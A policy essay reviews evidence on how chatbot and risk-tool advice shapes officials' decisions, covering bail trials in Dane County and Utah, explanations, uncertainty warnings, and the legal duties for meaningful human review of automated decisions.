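Officials may ignore advice they have to request, but may resent or stop reading advice that appears every time. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a British government unit, compared ways of offering a chatbot's help. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes the experiment, in which 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States answered questions designed to trigger known biases. One group had no AI, and another could click to chat with a version of Google's Gemini. BIT describes a third group as being "shown" the advice, though its members had to send the chatbot a message before they could answer. A fourth group also had to message the chatbot first, but it asked questions that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

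| Effect measured | No AI | Advice "shown" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: extra share keeping a worse meeting room after paying in full | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias: extra share choosing the worse route after bad luck on the better one | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring: shift in the median estimate of daily births in the US | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Decoy: fall in the share choosing the cheapest subscription | 10 points | 30 points |

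The anchoring result says little about sentencing, because the chatbot probably knew roughly how many babies are born each day.

The decoy was a print-only magazine subscription at the same price as print and online access together. BIT's user testing suggests why the AI made things worse. When the decoy was present, the chatbot could identify it as a trick but still recommend the option it made attractive. Without the decoy, the chatbot could wrongly call the higher price an anchor and steer people to the cheaper option. A court that tests its model on paired files, as described earlier, could find such inconsistencies before judges see the advice.

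The chatbot that people could choose to consult reduced anchoring but did not significantly reduce the sunk-cost or outcome effects. The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce any of the three, although its users took nearly ten minutes to finish, compared with six for people without AI. When BIT removed the AI and asked new questions about sunk costs and decoys, the groups that had used it did no better than the others. This gives offices little reason to expect that staff will learn better habits just by using such a system.

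These comparisons are less reliable than they look because many people dropped out. Without AI, 94% finished, compared with 83% of those who could click for help, 70% of the "shown" group and 65% of the reflective group. If the people who quit were those least willing to listen to a chatbot, its advice would look more effective than it was. BIT calculated worst-case bounds for the effect of dropout and found that some results could shrink substantially or reverse.

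If an office offers advice only on request, an official who is confidently wrong may never ask for it. The office can check for this with test files. If officials request advice no more often on the files they get wrong than on the rest, the advice is not reaching the cases where it could help.

Some systems withhold advice on certain cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) lists possible reasons, such as the model's uncertainty or the difficulty of the task. Its experiment withheld advice at random so that participants' reactions would not depend on any one rule. In an office the rule would matter, because caseworkers would learn it. If the system withholds advice only when its uncertainty is high, they may assume that any recommendation it gives is safe to follow.

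### A score or a recommendation

A recommendation, unlike a score, includes a choice about how much risk is acceptable. Albright found in Kentucky that a recommendation can change decisions without adding any information about the defendant.

Judges may find a score hard to use. The behavioural design organisation ideas42 (2021) asked judges how likely a defendant must be to return to court before they would release him without conditions. One replied, "I have never thought about it that way." The judges weighed reasons for and against release rather than comparing a percentage with a threshold. Rewording the number may not help. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues gave written cases to 246 people who work in pretrial courts. The participants' recommendations did not depend on whether the score described success or failure,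 or whether it was a probability or a frequency.

A recommendation is easier to understand, but judges can still disregard it. According to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025), New York City's tool recommended release on a promise to return for 79% of people charged with a violent felony between 2021 and 2023, and judges granted it to 25%. For misdemeanours, the figures were 92% and 78%. The much larger gap for violent charges fits the earlier finding that New York judges give too much weight to the current charge. The tool estimates only whether people will return to court, so judges may also have been considering dangers it does not measure.

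Anwar, Engberg and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, asked whether such disagreement protects the public. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* (2024), they found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judges who frequently followed them released over three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, but defendants assigned to the two groups had the same recidivism rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the recommendations more.

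Anwar and colleagues conclude that the reluctant judges could release more people without harming public safety. This is plausible, but they compared different judges and did not change what any judge saw. What the researchers observed about the judges explained only half of the variation in how often they followed the recommendations. A more prominent recommendation might not change the reluctant judges' behaviour.

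An office can tell that a score is failing if decisions don't vary with it at all. To check a recommendation, it should compare people just above and just below the cut-off. If officials treat the two groups very differently although their risks are nearly equal, the cut-off is determining the officials' decisions.

### With or without an explanation

Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it is right or wrong, although designers often hope they will help officials notice bad advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this effect on three tasks where the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. Berger and colleagues analysed data from expert dermatologists, who were also no more accurate with explained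 advice than with advice alone.

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a reason for such results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit, and so won't check an explanation if that takes as much work as doing the task. In their experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when checking them was easier than doing the task. For example, following a marked route through a maze to see whether it reaches the exit is much quicker than finding the route.

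A benefits system could show, for example, that a claim lacks a payslip for March and link to the page where it should be. The caseworker can check this in seconds. A bail tool might show that two missed court dates raised the defendant's score. The judge can check those dates and may find that one belongs to another man with the same name, but she can't use them to confirm whether the defendant will miss his next date.

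To test an explanation, the office should compare how often officials accept right advice and wrong advice when they see the explanation and when they don't. If acceptance of both rises by the same amount, the explanation is only making the system more persuasive.

### With or without a warning of uncertainty

A warning that the model is unsure could encourage an official to rely on her own judgement in the right cases. Buçinca and colleagues tested a simple version by showing some participants the AI's confidence as a percentage, next to its explanation, when it was uncertain. These participants did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

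A percentage can also hide how much a score depends on the developers' choices. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two similarly accurate models for a selective American university, using slightly different years of past admissions. Each model rated applicants from 1 to 10 by their chance of admission, and the ratings differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's rating the admissions staff saw. The staff saw no warning when the models disagreed, so the experiment tested whether the uncertainty affected their decisions, not whether displaying it helps.

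When the models disagreed, showing the higher rating raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out an effect much larger than one point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so a one-point rise would increase an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The result rules out a large effect on the class as a whole, but not an effect that would matter to an individual applicant.

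The experiment can't show whether the staff gave the ratings little weight or used them but disregarded small differences. The university presented the rating as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. A rating that came with advice to admit or reject might have had more influence.

An office could use the same method and mark every case on which two equally good models disagree. The advice is wrong more often on these cases, so the marking has failed if officials follow the advice as often on them as on unmarked cases.

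### Reasons for overriding and for agreeing

If officials must give a written reason only when they override the system, they have an incentive to agree with it. Requiring a reason for every decision removes that incentive but creates much more writing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much friction of this kind can add mental load and reduce performance.

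Asking for reasons in a random sample of decisions is a compromise, but only if overrides and agreements are equally likely to be sampled. Suppose officials make 1,000 decisions and override the system in 120. If the office asks for a reason for every override and for 120 of the 880 agreements, an official who overrides always has to write a reason, while an official who agrees has a 14% chance of having to, so overriding still takes more effort. If the office instead asks for reasons in a random quarter of all decisions, the expected effort is the same for both choices, and officials write 250 reasons. But the office then learns the reasons for only about 30 overrides, and the law may require more. An office should test this argument about incentives before relying on it.

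Officials can also cite the system's output as the reason for a decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an interview study of judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A form that accepts "high risk score" as a reason makes this easy. The form should instead ask for a fact in the file that supports the decision and that the official has checked herself. The office should be suspicious if the same phrase appears in hundreds of forms, or if judges cite high scores when they detain people but rarely cite low ones when they release them.

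### From volunteers and doctors to officials

The participants who chose ingredients or chatted with BIT's AI were members of the public with little at stake. Officials know their work better and have to answer for it, so these effects may be much larger or smaller in an office. The dropout rates are still a useful warning, because an annoyed caseworker who can't drop out of a compulsory chat may just type one word to get past it.

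The findings on pathologists apply better to tasks in which the answer is already in the file, such as checking whether a document meets a requirement. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Those with over 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five on a version of the weight of advice that runs from 0 to 1. Bail judges may not gain the same useful independence with experience, because they never learn how the people they detained would have behaved.

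The admissions staff most resembled officials who decide asylum or discretionary benefit claims, because they made real decisions, read long files and were free to disregard the score. But the score predicted the university's own past choices rather than a future event, and few people blame an admissions officer for a student who later fails. A judge who releases a defendant against the system's advice faces a different kind of pressure, so a court can't assume that a score would influence its judges as little.

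## Running a trial of officials with and without AI

Once a court has chosen a model and a way of showing its advice, it still needs to find out whether its judges decide better with that advice. The surest way is to run a trial at real hearings and choose at random, for each case, whether the judge sees the advice. The court can then compare the judge alone, the judge with the advice, and the tool alone. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) worked out how to make these comparisons even though nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released.

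### Assigning the advice

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple method used to test the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the number was even. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number came next. Staff calculated the scores for every case, so the researchers also knew what the tool would have recommended in cases where the judge got no printout.

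Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. The researchers therefore don't need to know why the judge decides as she does.

They do need the advice to affect a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. If a judge tells a man that a computer considers him dangerous, he may behave differently because he was told, and researchers will wrongly attribute the change to her decision.

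The advice in one case must also not change the judge's decisions in other cases. A judge who has read a hundred PSA printouts may have learned the points table and apply it in her head when there is no printout. That would shrink the difference between the groups and make the tool look less influential than it is.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

Suppose that a trial gives these results per 1,000 cases:

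| | Released and offended | Released and did not offend | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 150 | 550 | 300 |
| Judge with advice | 140 | 570 | 290 |

The court can see the false negatives directly. There are 150 without the advice and 140 with it, so the advice prevented 10. The false positives are hidden among the detained, but the court can still find out how much their number changed. Let $N$ be the number of people per 1,000 who would not offend if released. The judge either releases each of them or wrongly detains them, so

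$$N = 550 + FP_{\text{alone}} = 570 + FP_{\text{with advice}}$$

$N$ describes the defendants rather than the decisions, and random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average. It therefore cancels:

$$FP_{\text{alone}} - FP_{\text{with advice}} = 570 - 550 = 20$$

The advice prevented 20 false positives and 10 false negatives, or 30 mistakes per 1,000 cases. If $N$ is 600, the judge alone wrongly detained 50 people and was right in 80% of cases. If $N$ is 800, she wrongly detained 250 and was right in 60%. The court can't learn from the trial which is true, but the advice prevented 30 mistakes either way.

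The court needs far more than 1,000 cases in each group to be confident of an improvement this small. With 1,000 per group, the difference of 30 has a standard error of about 33, so chance alone could easily produce it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the court would need about 9,300 cases per group. Adjusting for recorded information about each defendant can reduce that number somewhat, but a small court should still expect to run the trial jointly with other courts.

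An asylum office usually can't run this calculation, because it seldom learns whether a claim deserved to succeed, even when it grants the claim. It could still randomly assign the AI advice and give some files to two officials, then check whether officials agree more often when they have the advice.

### Unequal costs

In that example the advice reduces both errors, so it helps however the court weighs them. Suppose instead that the second group had 140 people who were released and offended, and 530 who were released and did not. The advice would then prevent 10 false negatives but add 20 false positives. If $w$ is how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative, the change in harm per 1,000 cases is

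$$-10 + 20w$$

The advice reduces harm if $w$ is below 0.5 and increases it if $w$ is higher. A judge who considers a wrongful release four times as bad as a wrongful detention has a $w$ of 0.25 and would want this tool, while a judge who considers them equally bad has a $w$ of 1 and would not. The court should publish the change in each type of error separately, and should choose its $w$ before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can pick a value to fit the results.

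### What the tool would do alone

The tool alone did not decide any defendant's case in the trial, but the researchers know what it recommended in every case. Where the judge made the same decision, the tool would have been equally right or wrong, so the researchers only need to examine the disagreements to compare the two.

Suppose that in the group without advice, the judge released 200 people whom the tool would have detained. Of these, 50 offended and 150 did not. The tool would have avoided 50 false negatives but added 150 false positives, a net increase of 100 mistakes. The judge also detained 100 people whom the tool would have released, and nobody knows whether they would have offended. If none of them would have, the tool would have avoided 100 mistakes there, and its total would equal the judge's. If all of them would have, the tool would have made 200 more mistakes than the judge.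 So far, the researchers can conclude only that the tool would have made between 0 and 200 more mistakes than she did.

The other group narrows the range. Suppose that the tool recommends release for 600 of every 1,000 defendants:

| Tool recommends release | Released and offended | Released and did not offend | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Judge with advice | 105 | 435 | 60 |

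The second row shows that at least 435 of the 600 would not offend if released, and at least 105 would. Both rows describe the same mix of people, so at least 35 of the 100 whom the judge detained on her own would not have offended, and at least 5 would have. This narrows the range to between 10 and 130 more mistakes for the tool, so the court can conclude that the judge alone does better if both errors count equally. With a $w$ of 0.25, the range would include zero and the court couldn't tell which does better.

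The range is narrow when the judge seldom detains people whom the tool would release. The same data can also be used to test a tool that did not exist during the trial, if researchers can work out what it would have recommended in each case. But the data can't show how judges would respond to that tool's advice.

### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, where the choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment. They counted cash bail as a false positive when the person, if released on a signature bond, would not have been arrested for a new crime. Some people pay cash bail and are released, so not all of these false positives are wrongful detentions.

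The judge went against the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually by deciding more leniently. Seeing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). It did not significantly change the number of false positives, false negatives or total mistakes, overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants.

Ben-Michael and colleagues call these estimates relatively precise, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the trial reasonably powered. A court should be more cautious. An earlier version of the data, which Imai and colleagues published, is enough to repeat the subtraction:

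| | Cases | Signature bond, new arrest | Signature bond, no new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the printout | 943 | 211 | 494 |
| With the printout | 948 | 202 | 503 |

Per 1,000 cases, this comes to about 11 fewer false negatives and 7 fewer false positives. But the total, about 17 fewer mistakes, has a 95% margin of error of about 73 in either direction, so the printout might have prevented as many as 90 mistakes per 1,000 cases or caused as many as 55. Adjusting for defendants' records, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did, may narrow this range, but the trial provides much stronger evidence against a huge benefit than against a smaller but still useful one.

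The PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail (a false positive) substantially more often than the judge did, with no clear difference in false negatives. The evidence that it would have made more mistakes overall is weaker than the paper's heading ("PSA-Alone Decisions Are Less Accurate Than Human Decisions") suggests. Across all defendants, the judge alone was clearly better only if a false positive counted at least 1.78 times as much as a false negative. At lower ratios, down to 0.01, neither was clearly better.

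The researchers also asked a language model, Llama 3, to choose between bail and release. It too would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge, in every group of defendants they examined. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, so the result is a poor guide to current models. The model also received only the facts that go into the PSA, so a court would need a different test to find out whether a language model could use the police officer's account of the arrest.

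Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked when the judge should see the printout. The best simple rule they found was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores and a warning of violence. This rule would prevent about 10 more mistakes per 1,000 cases than never showing the printout, which is hardly enough to justify a separate procedure.

It is unclear how many judges took part in the trial. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, write that there was only one, but the county's documents refer to "Commissioners", the court officials who hold these hearings. If there was only one, the trial measured only how that person used the PSA. In Angelova's study, about 10% of bail judges did better than the algorithm and the rest did worse, so a second judge in Dane County might have produced a different result.

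### The final results

The 1,891 cases were about 40% of those enrolled. The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises its final report. The printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% without it. Greater use of cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

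Defendants were arrested or cited again before their case ended in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. The researchers found no significant difference in this rate, or in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness. These results are stronger evidence than the interim analysis because they cover more cases and a longer period, but they compare outcomes between the groups and don't show how many decisions were right.

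Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The PSA may have been bad at ranking people in Dane County, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. Or the bail decision itself may have little effect on what people do, since they estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would behave differently because of it. If that is right, even a perfect tool could have changed the outcome for at most 50 people in 1,000.

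In an interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found that the type and amount of bail varied much less when the commissioner had the printout. This suggests an effect that the outcome figures would not show. The two groups contained similar defendants, so the printout may have reduced noise, but it may also have led commissioners to ignore real differences between defendants. To distinguish these effects, the county would have had to give the same files to several commissioners.

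The trial also shows how hard it is to ensure that advice affects defendants only through the judge's bail decision. The prosecution and the defence saw the printout too. According to MDRC (2023), an American research organisation, the scores became available to judicial officers and pretrial caseworkers for all assessed cases in January 2020, which suggests that caseworkers had previously received them for only some cases. Greiner and colleagues explain that the printout's recommendation could include a level of supervision after release. Someone with a high score might then get the same signature bond but closer monitoring, and offend less because of it. Researchers who recorded only the type of bail would mistakenly conclude that the printout had improved the judge's bail decisions. A court can avoid part of this problem by withholding the score from everyone except the judge and by recording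 every condition she sets.

Dane County stopped randomizing before it had the trial's results. In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from January 2020 the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody. The final report came four years later, and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as a tool in use. Once every judge sees the advice in every case, no comparison group remains. A court should therefore decide before the trial what it will do while it waits for the outcomes, and which results would lead it to drop the tool.

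### A second trial, in Utah

The same research group ran a similar trial in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 first arrests there. The researchers randomised by defendant, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Judges decided from written files, without a hearing.

These judges were harsher than the PSA, whereas in Dane County the PSA was harsher. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the score, the judge imposed cash bail when the PSA would have recommended release without it. In cases decided with the score, the figure was 46.1%. Overall agreement between the judges and the PSA rose from about 42% to 48%, close to the rise in Dane County.

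The same subtraction can be done with the published tables. Per 1,000 cases, the number released without bail and later arrested for a new crime rose from about 22 to 30, while the number released and not arrested rose from about 161 to 206. The score therefore added about 8 false negatives and prevented about 45 false positives, and chance would not easily explain either difference. By this count the score helped, unless a false negative is more than about five times as bad as a false positive. This calculation is rough and uses unadjusted figures, but it shows why Dane County's null result may not hold for the PSA elsewhere.

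Imai and colleagues have a deeper objection to this way of counting. It calls cash bail correct whenever the person would have offended if released, even if he would have offended on bail as well. They sort defendants into four groups:

| | No new crime on cash bail | New crime on cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **No new crime if released** | Safe | Backlash |
| **New crime if released** | Preventable | Hopeless |

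Bail protects the public only in the "preventable" group, and in the "backlash" group it causes crime. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants would offend if released and that bail would stop only 50 of them. If a tool led the judge to set bail for the other 150, the count of false negatives would fall by 150 without any crime being prevented. Those 150 people might lose their jobs or homes while in jail.

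Researchers can't count the four groups directly, because they can't see how the same person would behave both with and without cash bail. Imai and colleagues can still estimate how good a set of decisions is on average by scoring each decision as the sum of one amount for what happened and another for what would have happened under the alternative. They must also assume that they have recorded everything that both influenced the judge and was related to how the defendant would behave. This is plausible in Utah, where they obtained the files the judges read, including the police officer's sworn statement. In Dane County, the judges also heard from lawyers, and much of what they heard isn't in the data.

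### People with AI against the better of the two

A trial that only compares officials with and without AI advice can't show whether the AI would do better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that on average people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. They also did worse on tasks that required a decision than on tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

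One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the advice is wrong. If so, the Dane County judge, who seems to have been at least as accurate as the PSA, was in a good position to gain from it. The trial found no significant gain, but its margin of error is too wide to contradict the meta-analysis. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about today's language models, and most participants were not officials with years of practice.

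These results are a reason to test the tool alone as well, even where the law requires a person to decide. Suppose that officials make 300 mistakes per 1,000 cases alone and 250 with advice, while the tool alone would make 200. The advice reduces mistakes by 50, but when officials override it, they add more mistakes than they correct. A trial that didn't test the tool alone would show only the improvement. With all three results, the office could look for the types of case in which overrides go wrong.

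### How the trial changes the judge

In most trials of this kind, the judge sees advice in half of her cases. After adoption she would see it in all of them, and she might respond to it differently. Raji and Liu argue that people like to decide consistently, so a judge who often has no score may prefer a routine that works without one. In a simple version of their model, the chance that she follows advice she disagrees with is

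$$J = b + a \times \text{share of cases with advice}$$

Suppose that $b$ is 0.2 and $a$ is 0.4, and that the tool would detain 10 more people in every 100 than the judge would on her own. If she gets advice in half of her cases, she follows it in 40% of the cases where she and the tool disagree, and the trial measures a 4-point rise in detention among the cases with advice. After full adoption she follows it in 60% of those disagreements and detention rises by 6 points, so the trial's estimate was a third too low.

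A trial can also overstate how much a judge will later heed the AI's warnings. Raji and Liu suggest that a judge who sees too many high-risk warnings may start to ignore them, as hospital staff do with alarms, and a half-sized trial shows her only half as many. Lowering the threshold for a warning produces more of them, so she may heed them less. In a third version of the model, she follows the advice less as she sees it fail. This requires quick feedback, which a benefits office that checks documents may have, but a bail judge often learns of a missed court date weeks later, if at all.

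Raji and Liu assumed these reactions, which nobody observed in Dane County, and used the trial's data to simulate their effects. In one simulation, changing how the advice was spread among judges changed its measured effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulation shows how sensitive the result could be if judges behave as the model assumes, but it isn't evidence that they do. The Dane County researchers had looked for signs that one case affected the next and found none. Raji and Liu reply that such a test detects effects of the order of cases, but would miss a judge who habitually ignored the score throughout the trial.

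They recommend randomising judges as well as cases. Some judges would get advice in every case and others in none, and a third group could get it in half of their cases. If judges who always have the advice follow it more often than those who have it half the time, the court will know that an ordinary trial understates the effect. But judges differ so much in severity that this design needs dozens of them. With only four, a single unusually strict judge in the full-advice group could produce the whole difference between groups.

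A smaller court could start by giving judges advice in half of all cases, then raise the share to 80% in randomly chosen courtrooms, leaving the other 20% without advice for comparison. If judges agree with the tool much more often after the change, the court should not use the first-stage results to predict the effects of full adoption.

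## Making human review a real safeguard

An office may have to keep a person in the process even if a trial shows that a tool makes fewer mistakes alone than when officials can override it. Many laws on automated decisions require human review, in which someone checks a system's output before or after it takes effect. Lawmakers usually assume that this person will catch the system's mistakes. The evidence on overrides does little to support that assumption unless the office equips its reviewers to do the job.

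### The legal duties

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The rule covers a benefit refusal issued without human review, but may not cover one that a caseworker signed. Regulators have tried to stop offices from exploiting this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes the British data protection regulator's warning that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a person has "rubber-stamped" it. The EU's Court of Justice also held, in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

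Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also specifically requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest defence, and Green cites research in which the bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's work. Article 26 requires offices to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

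Many uses of AI in benefits, policing, asylum and the courts are high-risk, although Article 6 exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision. The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lets organisations make more significant decisions without a person if they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what qualifies as meaningful.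 Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, an opinion piece written while the Act was still a bill, objects to giving ministers that power.

American federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. OMB calls AI "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. When appropriate, they must also offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. OMB gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system. It presumes that tools for bail, asylum risk assessments and benefit fraud are high-impact,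 but an agency can decide otherwise if an official documents the decision. The memorandum does not bind state courts, where most American bail hearings take place.

### How a reviewer can change a system's legal status

Some of these rules give an office a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer achieves nothing. If a caseworker approves each refusal with a click, the office keeps most of the savings from automation and can argue that the stricter rules do not apply.

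Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a small language model on online claims for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work. Claimants describe their condition in their own words, and the model finds the closest match on DWP's list. Software registers the claim under that match, and an official then reviews the case and decides whether to pay. DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, published in February 2025, states that only an agent, not the technology, makes the decision, but elsewhere describes the eligibility decision as made "by the system - with the agent overseeing".

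These two descriptions could put the tool in different legal categories. The first fits the rest of the document better. This review should be easier than most because an official can compare the claimant's words with the match in seconds. An older version of the tool turned "chronic fatigue" into "chronic renal failure", an error most officials would notice if they looked.

DWP lists the risk that the review will not be meaningful. In response, it trains officials and gives them an on-screen task to check the match, but it does not say how many wrong matches they correct. The model was right on 87% of 360 test cases, and DWP later reported a monthly average of 91.4%, which leaves 86 wrong matches in every 1,000. DWP says a planned check on live claims is "still outstanding" because staff seem content with the tool's accuracy. This is a poor reason to delay the check, because staff would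 also be content if they seldom noticed errors.

Froude argues that the "principal basis" test gives agencies an easy way out, because as long as a person made the final decision, they can say that the output was never a principal basis for anything. The Federation of American Scientists traces the test to the version of the memorandum that the Biden administration issued in 2024. Just Security reported an example from the US Department of Homeland Security, which had classed some tools as not affecting rights because a person reviews their output. Under the 2025 memorandum, that reason should not be enough, since OMB writes that a system can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The agency has to argue that the output itself matters little, which is easier to claim when a person reviews it.

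DHS (2024) gave a more reassuring account in its description of its 2024 inventory. It reported that it had re-examined every AI use in the department and found 39 that affected safety or rights. Of the 29 already in operation, it said, 24 met the required safeguards and the other five had short extensions. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), the department classified 35 law enforcement uses as high-impact in its 2025 inventory, so Froude's statement that DHS has declined to classify its AI tools for immigration enforcement that way is too sweeping.

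DHS's exemptions for other systems are harder to defend. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes two that lost the high-impact label in July 2026. Immigration officers use one, the Consular Consolidated Database, to search visa applicants' data and detect fraud with facial recognition. DHS wrote that the database's outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. DHS gave no reason for removing the label from the other, an identity app for travellers, and deleted its earlier description of the safeguards.

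An agency could test such a claim with a trial like Dane County's, withholding the output in a random share of cases to see whether officers decide differently without it.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that people cannot reliably perform any of these forms of oversight.

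An office can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions with a token reviewer. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and Green cites evidence that they usually don't. For example, police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. The policies that ask for meaningful oversight do not define it precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to override the system, understand how it works and avoid depending on it. However, officials' overrides often make decisions worse, explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive, and instructions do not eliminate automation bias.

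Green also explains why the task is so hard. An office usually adopts a system because it predicts better than the officials do, and then asks the same officials to judge when its predictions are wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out this problem in 1983 for people who monitor automatic controls in industry.

Green argues that the policies can then do harm by making a flawed tool acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence. If it does change sentences, Green argues, the court should ask whether it is good enough to do so, and can't settle that by pointing to the judge's discretion.

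Review can also shift blame to the person with the least control. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for deploying such a system.

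Green does not want machines to decide alone. He proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, and that the public or an elected body approve the justification. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that people can oversee it. It would test that oversight in experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners. M-25-21 meets part of this proposal by requiring tests and an impact assessment before deployment, but its minimum practices do not expressly include measuring how many errors the reviewers catch.

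### Where review can still help

Some officials catch errors. Green acknowledges that child welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, and Angelova's study found that about a tenth of bail judges improved on the algorithm. Green's pessimism is more justified for forecasts such as bail, where nobody can check the answer at the time, than for errors such as a missing payslip or a wrongly matched illness. An office should expect more from review when the reviewer can see something that the system could not.

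Review can also serve dignity, appeal and accountability, even if it does not lower the overall error rate. A woman who has lost her benefits may want to explain that her former employer reported the wrong wages, and to get an answer from someone who can correct the mistake. A court that later examines the case needs an official who can give reasons for the decision.

But human review serves none of them if the reviewer always confirms the machine's decision. The woman also gains little dignity from an official who silently approves her file before she knows about it. An appeal with a hearing would serve her better, although Green warns that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for one and may suffer the harm while they wait. The office can reduce these problems by explaining in the refusal letter how to appeal and by continuing payments until an official has heard her.

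If an office must prove that human review works before it uses a tool, as Green demands, it may keep a worse process in the meantime, and no one asks for the same proof about officials who decide alone. A small office also can't run a trial with thousands of cases, but it can test its reviewers on closed files with known answers. This is weaker evidence than a trial, but much better than assuming that review works.

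### Twelve flawed assumptions

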